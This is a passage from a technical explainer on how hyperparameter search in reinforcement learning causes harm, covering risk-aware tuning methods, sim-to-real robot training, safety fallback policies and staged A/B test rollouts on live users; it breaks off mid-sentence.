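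A single run would have shown that the first configuration was unsafe. With the second, a developer who drew a good seed might have concluded that the configuration was safe and deployed it.

When the average harm per run is high, every run adds a large amount to the expected harm of tuning. High variation between runs doesn't change the expected total for a given average and number of runs, but it makes the worst run worse. Developers also need more seeds before they can trust a comparison, and the extra runs cause more harm.

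Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, tackle variation with a search method called ERAHBO. It looks for configurations whose results are both good and steady, and scores each configuration x by

MV(x) = f(x) − wσ²(x)

where f(x) is the mean final return over repeated training runs, σ²(x) is the variance between those runs, and w expresses how much the developer dislikes variation. Suppose configuration A has a mean return of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, while B has a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 5. With w = 0.05, A scores 80 and B scores 93.75, so the method prefers B.

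ERAHBO fits one statistical model to the mean and another to the variance. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks the configuration with the highest score under optimistic assumptions, meaning the highest plausible mean and the lowest plausible variance.
2. It trains with that configuration at least twice, since a single run reveals nothing about variance.
3. It compares the configuration's optimistic score with the pessimistic score of the best configuration so far.
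4. If even the optimistic score is no better, it moves on. Otherwise it trains again, up to 20 times.

ERAHBO saves runs because most configurations drop out early. Che and colleagues tested it on 19 pairings of algorithm and task, with 512 configurations and 50 seeds for each. On the 12 pairings where every method closed half the gap between its starting point and the best score, ERAHBO needed an average of 108 runs to do so. An older risk-averse method needed 133 when it trained 20 times with each configuration and 139 when it trained twice. A search that ignored variance needed 198. These averages are quite uncertain, but any real reduction in runs would tend to reduce the harm from tuning.

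However, the search itself is not safe. ERAHBO has no limit on which configurations it may try, and its optimistic estimates for untested ones lead it to try them. It measures only the variance of the return, so a configuration that hits people in every run can count as perfectly steady. If that configuration also delivers many boxes, it may look promising enough to get the full 20 runs. Developers could subtract violations from the score, but ERAHBO would still have to run a dangerous configuration at least twice to identify it as dangerous.

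Che and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not directly target rare disasters or the probability of failure. The score also depends on the units of reward. If the developers in the example divided every reward by ten, A would score 9.8 and B about 9.5, so with the same w, the method would switch to preferring A. The tests used results from stored runs, so they did not show how the method performs in a live search.

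### Adjusting settings during the run

Alternatively, the algorithm can correct its own settings while it trains. Honari (2024), in *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gives safety as a reason for doing so. Safe learning methods add hyperparameters that need extensive trial and error, and a training run with the wrong values may seriously damage the machine or its surroundings.

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions. A setting called the temperature controls the size of that reward. The safe version also has a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the probability of a future violation. The highest acceptable estimate is a threshold, ε, which developers normally choose by hand.

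After each action, the algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. It records what happened. If there was a violation, it also saves the event in a separate memory and ends the episode.
2. It updates its estimates of future reward and of the probability of a violation.
3. It raises the penalty weight λ if the estimated probability is above ε and lowers it if the estimate is below.
4. It updates the policy using the new λ.
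5. It draws fresh examples from memory and calculates how a slightly different ε would have changed λ and therefore the new policy. It then adjusts ε accordingly.
6. It adjusts the temperature in a similar way, judging the updated policy by its expected reward and risk from the starting positions.

Steps 5 and 6 use meta-gradients. An ordinary gradient shows how a small change in the policy would affect the result, while a meta-gradient shows how a small change in a hyperparameter would affect the result through the policy. The threshold ε tightens if the changes that would most improve the policy's combined score for reward and safety would also make violations more likely, and loosens if they would make violations less likely.

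The threshold and the temperature both start at 1 on every task, so developers don't have to search for their starting values. They still have to choose the other settings, such as the starting penalty weight, the discount factors and the learning rates, which include new ones for the threshold and the temperature. Honari and colleagues started the penalty weight at 10 for two of their simulated tasks, 100 for another two and 1,000 for the fifth. They took these values from the version with a fixed threshold, which they had tuned. They set the safety critic's discount factor to 0.6, so by the usual rule of thumb it accounted for only the next two or three steps.

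The drawback of starting ε at 1 is that the threshold initially allows any level of risk, since a probability can't exceed 1. At that stage, only the starting penalty weight discourages the agent from taking risks. This weight is the most important setting that developers still choose by hand, and it matters especially at the beginning, when the agent is least skilled.

In simulation, adjusting the threshold automatically removed the need to search for one but did not reliably improve safety. Compared with a fixed threshold, it reduced the violation rate from 0.69 to 0.20 when a mobile robot had to close a drawer, and from 0.66 to 0.004 when an arm had to push a box without toppling it. It also did better at turning an egg without dropping or crushing it. But the rate rose from 0.10 to 0.31 for a car driving in a circle and from 0.42 to 0.49 for a walking humanoid.

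The researchers then trained the algorithm on a real Kinova arm, which had to carry a full mug of coffee to another cup and pour it in. The reward depended on the distance to the cup and, once the mug was within 5 centimeters, on how well it was tilted. Spilling coffee or hitting something counted as a violation. For comparison, they trained four versions in a simulator, with different rewards and constraints, and tried the resulting policies on the arm.

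The policy trained on the real arm achieved results comparable to those in simulation. Making spillage a constraint produced smoother movements than rewarding low acceleration alone, but fewer successful pours. The test shows that the method can learn a real task with little tuning, but the safety of that learning remains unclear because Honari and colleagues report jerk, acceleration and success rates without counting spills or collisions during training.

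Settings that adjust themselves could still greatly reduce the harm from tuning. Trying every combination of five thresholds, five temperatures and three starting penalty weights takes 75 configurations. If the threshold and temperature adjust themselves, only three configurations remain. Tuning harm falls by the same proportion if the average harm per run stays the same and the learning rates for these adjustments don't need their own search.

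### Training a population

Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for good hyperparameters and adjusts them during the same run. Developers start a group of agents with different configurations and train them in parallel. At regular intervals, the weakest agents copy the neural networks and hyperparameters of the strongest, then change the copied hyperparameters slightly and continue training. A single run typically goes through 10 to 20 such changes, according to Becktepe and colleagues. The run produces a trained agent and a schedule of hyperparameters, such as a learning rate that starts high and is lowered later.

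Because the agents train at the same time, the whole search can take about as long as one run, but training in parallel doesn't reduce the number of unsafe steps. If 20 robots each take a million steps at an average cost rate of 0.05, they take a million unsafe steps in total, whether they train at the same time or one after another. When runs are sequential, developers can also drop a dangerous setting after its first accident and avoid similar ones, whereas in a population several robots may already be using such settings.

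Copying can reduce harm because an agent that takes over a trained network does not have to learn about walls from scratch, as every new agent in an ordinary search does. But every agent in the first generation still goes through the clumsy early phase. And if the method ranks agents by reward alone, a fast and reckless robot can pass its habits on to the rest of the fleet.

There is also little evidence that population-based training produces better results that would make up for the harm. In the comparison by Becktepe and colleagues, it did not beat ordinary Bayesian optimization on average, and in two earlier comparisons it performed worst overall. All three comparisons measured reward in simulators. A version that also ranked robots by violations might do better on safety, but none of the comparisons tested one.

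### One configuration for every task

Some researchers try to make the search unnecessary. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, an algorithm that used one configuration to learn more than 150 tasks, including playing video games, controlling simulated robots and collecting diamonds in Minecraft. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy mostly on sequences that the model predicts.

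Much of its robustness comes from bringing different tasks to a common scale. For example, it compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

Replacing a positive value x with ln(1 + x) turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000 into about 6.9. A learning rate that suits small rewards is then less likely to cause excessively large updates when rewards are large.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) used one set of hyperparameters for 104 simulated control tasks. Dreamer 4 (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, without acting in the game during training. Such progress reduces the need for new searches, and learning from recordings can also avoid much of the trial and error within a run.

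The algorithms' developers still had to search for these fixed settings, but they did so mainly in games and simulators, where the search used computing time and hurt no one. People who later use the same settings on a real machine benefit from that search. This is probably the best outcome one can hope for, provided that the settings work on the new task. If the developers had searched on real machines, any harm would belong in the algorithm's safety record, even if later users never had to repeat the search.

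Whether a configuration works on a new task depends partly on how many tasks its developers used to choose it. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with 10,000 simulated experiments. Each used two randomly chosen groups of tasks, out of six, to select a configuration, then tested it on all six. The algorithm that performed best varied considerably with the choice of groups, and varied even more when selection used three seeds per configuration instead of 100. The results were notably more stable when selection used three groups instead of two. DreamerV3's long list of tasks is therefore evidence in its favor, although working in a warehouse full of people differs from all of them.

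A fixed configuration for learning does not determine the safety settings. DreamerV3 maximizes reward and has no separate cost limit. SafeDreamer, a later version for tasks with constraints, adds a cost limit and, in some variants, a penalty weight that changes during training. A developer might take the learning rate and network size from DreamerV3 and still have to find out how cautious the robot should be. Even if no setting needs tuning, the agent can still violate safety constraints as it explores during its single training run.

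### Agents that never stop learning

The usual kind of hyperparameter search may not make sense for an agent that is supposed to keep learning after deployment. In *Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for testing every configuration over the agent's whole lifetime, which in a video game might be 200 million frames, and then reporting the best result over a lifetime of the same length. An agent in a real environment has only one lifetime, so its developers can't repeat it with each configuration to find out which would have been best.

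Tuning over an agent's full lifetime also hides differences between algorithms. Mesbahi and colleagues found that standard algorithms did about as well as those designed for continual learning when tuned this way, but worse when tuning was limited to a small share of the lifetime. A likely reason is that a full-length search can find settings that happen to suit later changes in the environment, which no developer could know about in advance.

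They therefore propose to tune on only a small percentage of the lifetime and keep the chosen settings for the rest. This would also limit tuning harm. If the warehouse developers tried their 27 configurations with three seeds each, for 1% of a lifetime per run, the trials would take 81% of a lifetime instead of 81 lifetimes. The number of violations would probably fall by less than the number of steps, as with early stopping.

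Short trials can also lead a developer to choose the wrong hyperparameters. A high learning rate may look best in the first weeks because the robot improves quickly, then make its behavior unstable months later. That harm would occur after the search, during the remaining 99% of the robot's life, so tuning harm would not include it. A developer who uses short trials has to keep watching for violations after deployment, while the robot is still learning.

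## Robots: tuning in simulation and on hardware

Robot developers can often train a policy in a simulator and then transfer it to a physical system, an approach called sim-to-real. Most bad runs then happen in simulation, where they can't cause physical damage. How much this reduces the harm from tuning depends on what developers still have to try on the real machine.

### From the first simulation to the working machine

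The warehouse project would begin in a simulated building, where a robot can drive into the shelves repeatedly without damaging anything. The developers would use it to find out which algorithms learn at all, whether the reward makes sense and which learning rates clearly fail.

Next, the developers run the finished policies on the real robot with learning switched off. These tests can break something, but they are short and the policies can already drive. If the results are poor, the developers may let the robot continue learning on the real floor. This is the most dangerous stage, because the robot takes exploratory actions again and its policy keeps changing. Runs at either stage add to the tuning harm if the developers use them to choose a configuration.

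Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, tuned hyperparameters in simulation but trained the driving policy on the road in a full-sized car, so they transferred only the settings. Their simulator generated country roads with varied weather and surfaces. They used it to choose the learning rate, the number of updates after each episode and the rule for ending an episode. The simulated car reliably learned to follow its lane within ten episodes.

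The same settings then worked on a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car that weighs 500 kilograms and started with an untrained network. This supports the idea that a simulator can be accurate enough for tuning even when developers don't rely on it for training. It is only one car and one simple task, however, and the team did have to adjust the exploration noise, which follows the rule

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

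Here x is the deviation that the algorithm adds to the policy's chosen action, ε is a random number, σ sets the size of each random kick, and θ sets how quickly the deviation returns to its average μ. With the simulator's θ of 0.6, 40% of a kick remains after one step and 16% after two. Small kicks that fade quickly are easier for a safety driver to anticipate, but larger ones expose the agent to more situations. Kendall and colleagues had to change the noise settings, which determined how erratically the car drove, until the real car moved much as the simulated one had.

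The car trained on a 250-meter stretch of private road. An episode ended when the car exceeded 10 km/h or the safety driver took over, and the driver then returned the car to the middle of the lane. Learning directly from camera images took 35 episodes and 37 minutes, after which the car averaged 143 meters between interventions in a test. A version that first compressed the images needed 11 episodes and 15 minutes, and the driver never had to intervene in its test.

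The car covered only 299 meters in the 35 training episodes. The average episode ended after about 8.5 meters, barely more than the 7.35 meters that the car covered between interventions when driving randomly. If the team had searched on the car with 81 such runs, as in the warehouse example, the driver would have had to reset it more than 2,800 times. The published figures are the best for each version, so they don't show how much other driving took place.

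### Domain randomization

Developers who transfer the policy itself need it to work on a robot that differs from the simulated one. In domain randomization, they vary the simulated physics from episode to episode. A policy that works with many levels of friction is more likely to work with the real robot's friction.

In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023), Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues used this method for a robot with three finger-like arms, which had to push a cube to a target or lift it and turn it to a given position. For each simulated episode, they drew friction and other physical values from a range that probably included the real ones. They also added noise to the robot's observations and actions, applied random forces to the cube and simulated the delay of the camera images, which was typically 100 to 200 milliseconds.

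One training run for the lifting policy took 1.72 billion steps. At 50 decisions a second, the robot would need more than a year of continuous operation to complete them. A search that needs runs of this length has to take place in simulation, even if safety is not a concern.

The ranges are themselves hyperparameters. If the range for friction is too narrow, the real floor's friction may fall outside it, and if it is too wide, the robot may become needlessly cautious. A more realistic simulator helps, but it can be too slow for an extensive search.

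### What the simulator leaves out

Randomization can compensate for a wrong value in the simulator but not for a missing physical effect. Gürtler and colleagues give contact as an example. Their robot has soft fingertips, while common simulators treat colliding objects as rigid. On hardware, abrasion also changes the friction, motors respond differently as they warm up, dust interferes with the cameras, and individual robots differ slightly from one another.

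The policies that Gürtler and colleagues trained in simulation pushed the cube successfully in 95% of simulated episodes and 92% of real ones. For lifting, which depends more on contact, success fell from 87% in simulation to about 66% on the real robots. To find out why learning from real data was harder, the researchers raised the simulated noise to as much as twice the level they had measured on the robots, but performance declined only slowly. Since the simulator already included delays, they concluded that bending parts and complex contact were more likely causes.

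Some problems appeared only on the real robots. Policies from the simulator tended to make the fingers vibrate, which increased wear and could make the robot drop the cube. In response, the researchers penalized abrupt changes of action and, in one version, smoothed the actions during training. Performance on the robots also varied so much between random seeds that they ran policies from 20 seeds on hardware before keeping the best and rejecting the other 19.

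People are harder to simulate than fingertips because they react to what the robot does. The car in *Learning to Drive in a Day* met other drivers even on its private road. When this interrupted an episode, the team could use an "undo" command to remove the episode from the training data and restore the earlier policy. This makes sense for learning, since the car had not necessarily done anything wrong, but a record of harm from tuning should include these episodes because they brought the car near the public.

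### Whether good settings remain good

Experiments on the cube robots directly test whether settings that do well in the simulator also do well on the machine. Gürtler and colleagues recorded their trained policies in simulation and on hardware, then used the recordings for offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from existing data without acting.

One of the algorithms, conservative Q-learning (CQL), did not learn with its default settings, so the researchers trained it with 405 configurations on simulated recordings of pushing. Most of the configurations did badly. With the one they chose, CQL succeeded in only 3% of episodes when trained and tested in simulation, but in 54% when trained and tested with the real robots. The researchers suggest that the greater variety in the real recordings may have helped.

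A developer who saw only the 3% might have given up on CQL. That decision would have been reasonable, because CQL was still the worst of the five algorithms on hardware, but the 3% would have been the wrong reason for it. The five algorithms ranked in the same order on the simulated and real recordings of expert pushing, although their scores did not carry over.

The ranking also changed for lifting. The researchers tuned every algorithm on simulated data, then trained it with the chosen settings on simulated and real recordings. CQL almost never succeeded. Behavioral cloning copies the recorded actions, while CRR, AWAC and IQL give more weight to actions that turned out well. The table shows the success rates of these four algorithms when they learned from expert recordings.

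| Algorithm | Simulation, default settings | Simulation, tuned settings | Real robots, default settings | Real robots, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 64% | 80% | 27% | 28% |
| CRR | 80% | 84% | 57% | 54% |
| AWAC | 75% | 84% | 24% | 31% |
| IQL | 47% | 80% | 29% | 48% |

Tuning raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points in simulation and 6 on hardware, where most of the improvement came from IQL. AWAC tied for first in simulation after tuning but did much worse than IQL on the real robots. Gürtler and colleagues conclude that tuning offline algorithms in simulation may have limited benefits for real environments.

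They trained five seeds per configuration and tested each pushing policy in 48 trials of 15 seconds, so testing one configuration on hardware took an hour. Testing all 405 this way would have taken 405 robot-hours. Tuning in simulation avoided that wear on the robots but made the choice of configuration less reliable.

Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots*, tested four standard algorithms on tasks with several commercially available robots and analyzed how strongly the results depended on the hyperparameters. Because they ran the comparison directly on hardware, the bad configurations also had to run on physical robots.

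The algorithms were highly sensitive to their settings, and the ranking of those settings did not carry over between tasks. Developers who want the best performance therefore have to tune again for each task. But the best configuration from one task often led to effective learning on others, even with a different robot, so it made a reasonable default.

For reducing harm during tuning, the second result matters more. A warehouse developer could start with settings that worked on another robot and accept somewhat slower learning, instead of searching for the best settings while the robot operates around people. This is a good choice if the borrowed settings are also safe. Mahmood and colleagues judged settings by how well the robots learned, and a setting that makes an arm learn quickly on a bench could make a mobile robot take too many risks in a crowded aisle.

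### A cautious policy in reserve

A simulator can also provide a backup policy for learning on the real machine. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm in which a cautious prior policy takes over whenever the learning policy's next action looks too risky. The prior policy may come from a simulator or from recorded data. It has to be safe, but it doesn't need to be very good at the task.

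SOOPER works as follows:

1. It learns a model of the robot's motion, using several neural networks. Where their predictions disagree, it treats the model as uncertain.
2. Before each action, it estimates the future cost if the robot takes that action and then follows the prior policy. It adds a charge for uncertainty.
3. If the cost so far plus this estimate is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses.
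4. After each episode, SOOPER updates the model and trains the learning policy on imagined episodes. It ends an imagined episode wherever the prior policy would take over, and credits the agent with a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from there.

Because of step 4, the agent learns to avoid these takeovers if it can get more reward without them. It also receives a bonus for exploring where the model is uncertain. As the model improves, the robot needs the prior policy less often.

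The test in step 3 is

C + γᵗQ(s, a) < d, where Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵏ(cₖ + λₚuₖ)]

C is the cost so far, d is the budget, cₖ is the predicted cost k steps ahead and uₖ is the uncertainty of that prediction. The pessimism weight λₚ determines how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 3, and after discounting, the predicted costs total 4 and the uncertainties total 2. With a weight of 1, the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which is within the budget, so the robot takes the action. With a weight of 2, the sum is 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, which is over the budget, so the robot switches to the prior policy.

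Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. The proof assumes that the uncertainty estimates are sound, that the developers know limits on how complicated and how abrupt the robot's motion can be, and that the prior policy is safe under every initially plausible version of that motion. As in the guarantee by Vignola and colleagues, the developers must supply this knowledge before the first run.

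The theorem also gives a formula for the pessimism weight:

λₚ = C̄ × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n)β/σ

Here n is the number of state variables, σ is the amount of random noise in the motion, β is the width of the model's confidence range and C̄ is an upper bound that depends on the largest possible cost. The weight is very sensitive to the discount factor γ, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the middle term from 9 to 99. Nobody knows β exactly for a real robot and a set of neural networks, so in practice the weight is another hyperparameter.

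The researchers compared several weights in a simulated task in which a cart must swing up a pole without leaving a permitted zone. Higher weights consistently kept the cost within the limit but produced slightly less reward than lower weights. As with cost limits, a search that optimized only for reward would tend to choose the less safe values.

A small remote-controlled race car then trained on real hardware, making 60 decisions a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tires. The cost of hitting a tire grew with the car's kinetic energy, so a crash counted for more than a gentle touch. The prior policy came from a simulator. Across five seeds, the car roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

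In a second test, the prior policy came from about 25,000 real transitions, roughly ten minutes of driving, which the researchers had recorded with the simulator-trained policy. SOOPER again improved on the prior policy and stayed within the limit. The ten minutes do not include the subsequent learning on the car.

Neither the description of the car experiments nor the comparison of weights explains how the researchers set λₚ for the car. If they tried several values on the car, those runs add to the harm from tuning, and the runs where λₚ was too low would have lacked the protection the method is meant to provide.

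Once developers have a safe prior policy, a sound model and a high enough weight, they can more safely tune other settings, such as the size of the exploration bonus. In simulation, both very small and very large bonuses reduced the reward. Developers could search for a good value on the real car while the same takeover rule limited unsafe behavior in every run. Few methods offer this protection, but because all the runs would share one prior policy, a mistake in it could affect the whole search.

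### Automated search before the robot moves

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way to avoid running the hyperparameter search on the robot. Its policy controls an arm from camera images and written instructions, and learns from human demonstrations rather than by trial and error. An AI agent chose some of its hyperparameters.

For a fruit-picking task, the agent launched short training runs of 1,000 steps at four learning rates. It measured how far the predicted movements differed from those in 30 demonstrations it had kept out of training. The errors, from the lowest learning rate to the highest, were 0.417, 0.449, 0.410 and 0.461. The agent kept the third learning rate, tested other batch sizes without finding a better one, and trained for longer with the chosen settings. Only the version with the lowest error went on to the robot tests.

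The errors rise, fall and rise again as the learning rate increases. This looks more like chance than a real effect, so the agent may not have found the best value. But no robot had to move during the comparison, so a poor learning rate could not damage anything.

A policy that closely predicts a demonstrator's movements can still fail on the robot, because a small mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covered. The method also requires demonstrations for comparison. If an agent learns by trial and error, its good behavior may look very different from the recordings, and developers then need other ways to judge a configuration from logged data.

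### Fast learning and physical safeguards

Some robots now learn so quickly that developers can skip the simulator. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents software for training robot arms directly on hardware, starting from 20 human demonstrations. An arm took 20 minutes to learn to insert a component into a circuit board, 31 minutes to learn to route a cable, and 105 minutes to learn to move an object from one bin to another and back. It then succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Researchers at another university used the software to train their own arm to insert a peg, which took 19 minutes of training.

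Shorter runs give an untrained robot less time to do damage, but they also make searching on hardware more tempting. At 20 minutes a run, the 81-run search from the warehouse example would take 27 hours. Luo and colleagues report the training time for each policy but not how many runs they discarded while developing the system.

They do describe a safeguard that works with any hyperparameters. The policy sends the arm a target position ten times a second, and a separate controller moves the arm toward it, adjusting the force 1,000 times a second. The controller acts like a damped spring and pulls harder when the target is farther away. If the policy sets a target inside a table, the arm could press down hard enough to break something. The controller therefore moves the target to within a small distance Δ of the arm's current position, which limits the force from the spring and damper to

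kₚΔ + 2k_dΔf

where kₚ is the stiffness, k_d is the damping and f is the controller's frequency. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter and a Δ of 5 millimeters, the spring part can contribute at most 5 newtons. Because the controller applies the limit 100 times for every action of the policy, the arm can still move quickly through free space. Developers do have to choose Δ and the stiffness, but they can work these out from the force that the parts can withstand, without letting an untrained policy find the breaking point.

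The cube robots in Tübingen use barriers for a similar purpose. Each works inside a closed housing with a high rim that keeps the cube within reach. After every six or eight episodes, the system checks the robot's cameras, joints and tracking, and if a check fails, it shuts the robot down and alerts the staff. Policies from the simulator had trouble retrieving a cube that lay against the rim, so Gürtler and colleagues added a fixed movement that pushed the cube away between episodes. Because a safeguard can change the task, developers should include it in the simulator too.

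A person who resets the robot can also stop a bad run early. In the driving experiment, however, the safety driver sat in the car. Human supervision protects the machine and bystanders partly by exposing a trained volunteer or employee to the remaining risk.

Simulation probably removes most of the harm from tuning a robot arm in a work cell or a car on an empty road, because nearly all the bad configurations can fail in simulation and the few remaining hardware runs are well supervised. Calculating the exact share of harm removed would require counting violations across all hardware runs, including discarded ones, and neither Kendall and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report that count.

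The estimate is less favorable for a robot that works among people, because the simulator is least reliable at predicting their behavior. Developers can still make bad runs less dangerous by limiting the robot's speed, whichever configuration is in control. The Twizy has one sixty-fourth as much kinetic energy at 10 km/h as at its top speed of 80 km/h, but it weighs 500 kilograms and can still injure a pedestrian at the lower speed.

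## Systems that learn from live users

People make up nearly the whole environment of a news feed, a notification service or a chatbot. To learn how users will react to a new setting, developers usually have to try it on some of them, so each step of the search is an experiment on people.

### How live tuning works

LinkedIn's feed mixes posts from a member's contacts with job recommendations, ads and other items. For every candidate item u, prediction models estimate how likely member m is to respond in various ways, and the feed ranks the items by a weighted sum:

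score(m, u) = P₁(m, u) + x₂P₂(m, u) + x₃P₃(m, u)

P₁ is the probability that the member likes, comments on or shares something, P₂ that the member is active on the feed, and P₃ that the member applies for a job. The weights x₂ and x₃ are hyperparameters, so somebody has to decide how much a job application counts relative to a like.

The standard way to choose a configuration is an A/B test. The company assigns users to groups at random, and each person stays in the same group. One group keeps the current settings, and each of the others gets a new configuration, or variant. After some days, the company compares the groups. Testing one variant corresponds to one training run for a robot.

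*Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (Agarwal et al., 2018) describes how LinkedIn automated these tests. Every hour, the system updates a statistical model of how the weights affect each metric. The more likely a setting is to be the best, the more often the system serves it to members. The goal was to raise the rate of likes, comments and shares without letting the other metrics fall by more than 1%. A 36-hour search gave better trade-offs than seven days of tuning by hand. By 2020, LinkedIn also used the system for ads, notifications and contact suggestions, according to *Rise of the Machines* (Gupta and Ouyang, 2020).

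The 1% limit steers the search toward acceptable settings, but the search can still try unacceptable ones. The system sometimes picks a configuration at random from the whole permitted range to avoid settling on a mediocre one, so some members get a feed that nobody expects to be good.

Other large platforms tune in similar ways. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) reports that Facebook had run dozens of live searches with Bayesian optimization. YouTube fits a simple mathematical model to past experiments to choose the next ones, according to Unofficial Google Data Science's *Towards optimal experimentation in online systems* (2024).

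### Measuring exposure

Users of the current version already experience some harm, so the search is responsible only for the excess. If variant i reaches nᵢ users for tᵢ days and adds Δᵢ harmful events per user per day, the exposure is

E = Σᵢ nᵢ tᵢ Δᵢ

A variant that does less harm than the current version should count as zero, because a benefit to one group doesn't undo the harm to another.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million daily users and gives one harmful answer per 1,000 users per day. Its developers test ten variants for two weeks, each on 1% of users (100,000 people). Seven variants are no worse than the current version. Two raise the rate to 1.5 per 1,000, and each adds 700 harmful answers over the two weeks. The last raises it to 5 per 1,000 and adds 5,600. Together, these three variants add 7,000 harmful answers, 80% of them from the last one. Stopping that variant after two days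 would reduce the total to 2,200.

A long test on a small group of users can do more damage than a short test on a large group. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), a paper about experiments at LinkedIn, gives the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks costs as much as launching it to everyone for 1.4 days, while testing it on 50% for two days costs as much as a full launch for one day. The 10% test is also too small to detect the loss.

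### Raising the share step by step

Most companies therefore ramp up, starting with a small group of users and enlarging it in steps. When Xu and colleagues wrote, LinkedIn ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, and an average experiment went through four steps of about six days each. Xu and colleagues propose going through the early steps faster and using them only to check for danger. They leave accurate measurement to the step at 50% of users, which they say should last at least a week.

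They define the risk of giving a change to a share q of users as

R(q) = |δ| × r × q

where δ is the relative change in a metric among the users affected and r is the share of users whom the change can affect at all. If a change lowers clicks by 2% and can affect half of all users, then testing it on 10% of users puts 0.1% of the company's clicks at risk, and testing it on 25% risks 0.25%. With a tolerance of 0.2%, the test may grow to 10% but not to 25%. (The full formula sets a minimum for r and q, so that a terrible change counts as risky even in a tiny group.) The formula uses the size of δ without its sign because LinkedIn had often seen an apparent improvement turn out to be bad.

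The permitted steps are 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. Every day, an algorithm applies these rules:

1. If it is about 99% sure that the risk is too high at every step, it stops the ramp.
2. If it is at least 83% sure that the risk is tolerable at some larger step, it moves to the largest such step.
3. Otherwise it waits for more data, but after seven days without a decision it recommends going ahead.

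The first two rules require stronger evidence to stop a change than to expand it. Xu and colleagues accept up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that is too risky, because LinkedIn has other systems that catch bad experiments quickly. The third rule allows a change to expand when evidence is lacking. This makes sense for a new font color, but a rare and serious harm could easily go unnoticed for a week.

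The researchers replayed the rules on data from 484 past experiments. The algorithm stopped 29% of them before they reached half of all users, but almost half of those stops came only at the 25% step. The replay probably understates the danger of early tests, because it included only experiments that had run on half of all users for at least a week and so left out changes that LinkedIn had withdrawn earlier.

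LinkedIn's tolerance also applies to one experiment on one day, so ten variants could each use it up every day. *Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) instead sets a loss budget for the entire rollout and an accepted probability of exceeding it, and divides that probability among the steps. Before each step, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget remains and calculates the largest group that is unlikely to exceed that amount. The group grows quickly when the change proves harmless and shrinks to zero when the budget appears to be used up.

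This is close to a limit on the harm from tuning, but the budget covers only one change, so developers with ten variants would have to divide it among them. The method also assumes that one user's experience does not affect other users, which is doubtful on a social network.

### Staying close to a baseline

A company can also require that the search never cost it more than a fixed share of what it would have earned without searching. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies this rule for bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options whose average rewards they have to learn. One option is the default, such as the current website. At every moment, the total expected reward so far must be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned by then.

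The difference between the two is a budget:

Zₜ = (expected reward so far) − (1 − α)μ₀t

Here μ₀ is the default's average reward and t is the number of visitors so far. If the default averages 0.10 clicks per visitor and α is 0.1, each visitor who sees the default adds 0.01 to the budget. Each visitor who sees a variant that averages 0.04 clicks subtracts 0.05.

For each visitor, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues does the following:

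1. It calculates a plausible range for the average reward of every option.
2. It picks the option with the highest upper end, which is either good or still uncertain.
3. It calculates what the budget would be after showing that option if the variants' rewards were all at the lower end of their ranges.
4. If the result is not negative, it shows the option. Otherwise it shows the default.

An untested variant might earn nothing, so its first trial needs a budget of 0.09, which builds up after nine visitors see the default. Wu and colleagues prove that their method adds only a fixed amount to the worst-case loss from learning, and that some such addition is unavoidable. They also prove that the loss is multiplied under a simpler approach, which shows everyone the default until the budget can cover the worst case and only then starts to learn.

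The rule protects the company's revenue much better than it protects users. It applies to the total across all users, so a small group can have a terrible experience as long as enough others have seen the default. It also measures reward rather than harm, so a variant that gets clicks by making people angry would add to the budget. If developers had a measure of users' welfare, they could use it in place of clicks.

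The rule is even weaker when actions have delayed effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the default may then not immediately rebuild the budget. For example, a chatbot that goes back to its old version is still talking to people the new version upset.

### A few live tests and many simulated ones

Companies simulate their users with limited success. LinkedIn first tuned its feed in a simulator based on past data, but the simulator could not keep up with changes to the site, as the company's engineers explain in KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking*.

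Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, found a way to use a simulator at Facebook despite its errors. The simulator replayed recorded visits to the News Feed with different ranking weights and predicted how people would have responded. Its results were correlated with those of live tests but usually exaggerated the effects, especially for settings far from the current ones, probably because it did not model people's limited time and attention.

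The method fits one statistical model to both kinds of results, so that it can learn how the simulator errs. In the main example, the researchers tuned 13 weights to improve one metric while keeping three others within limits:

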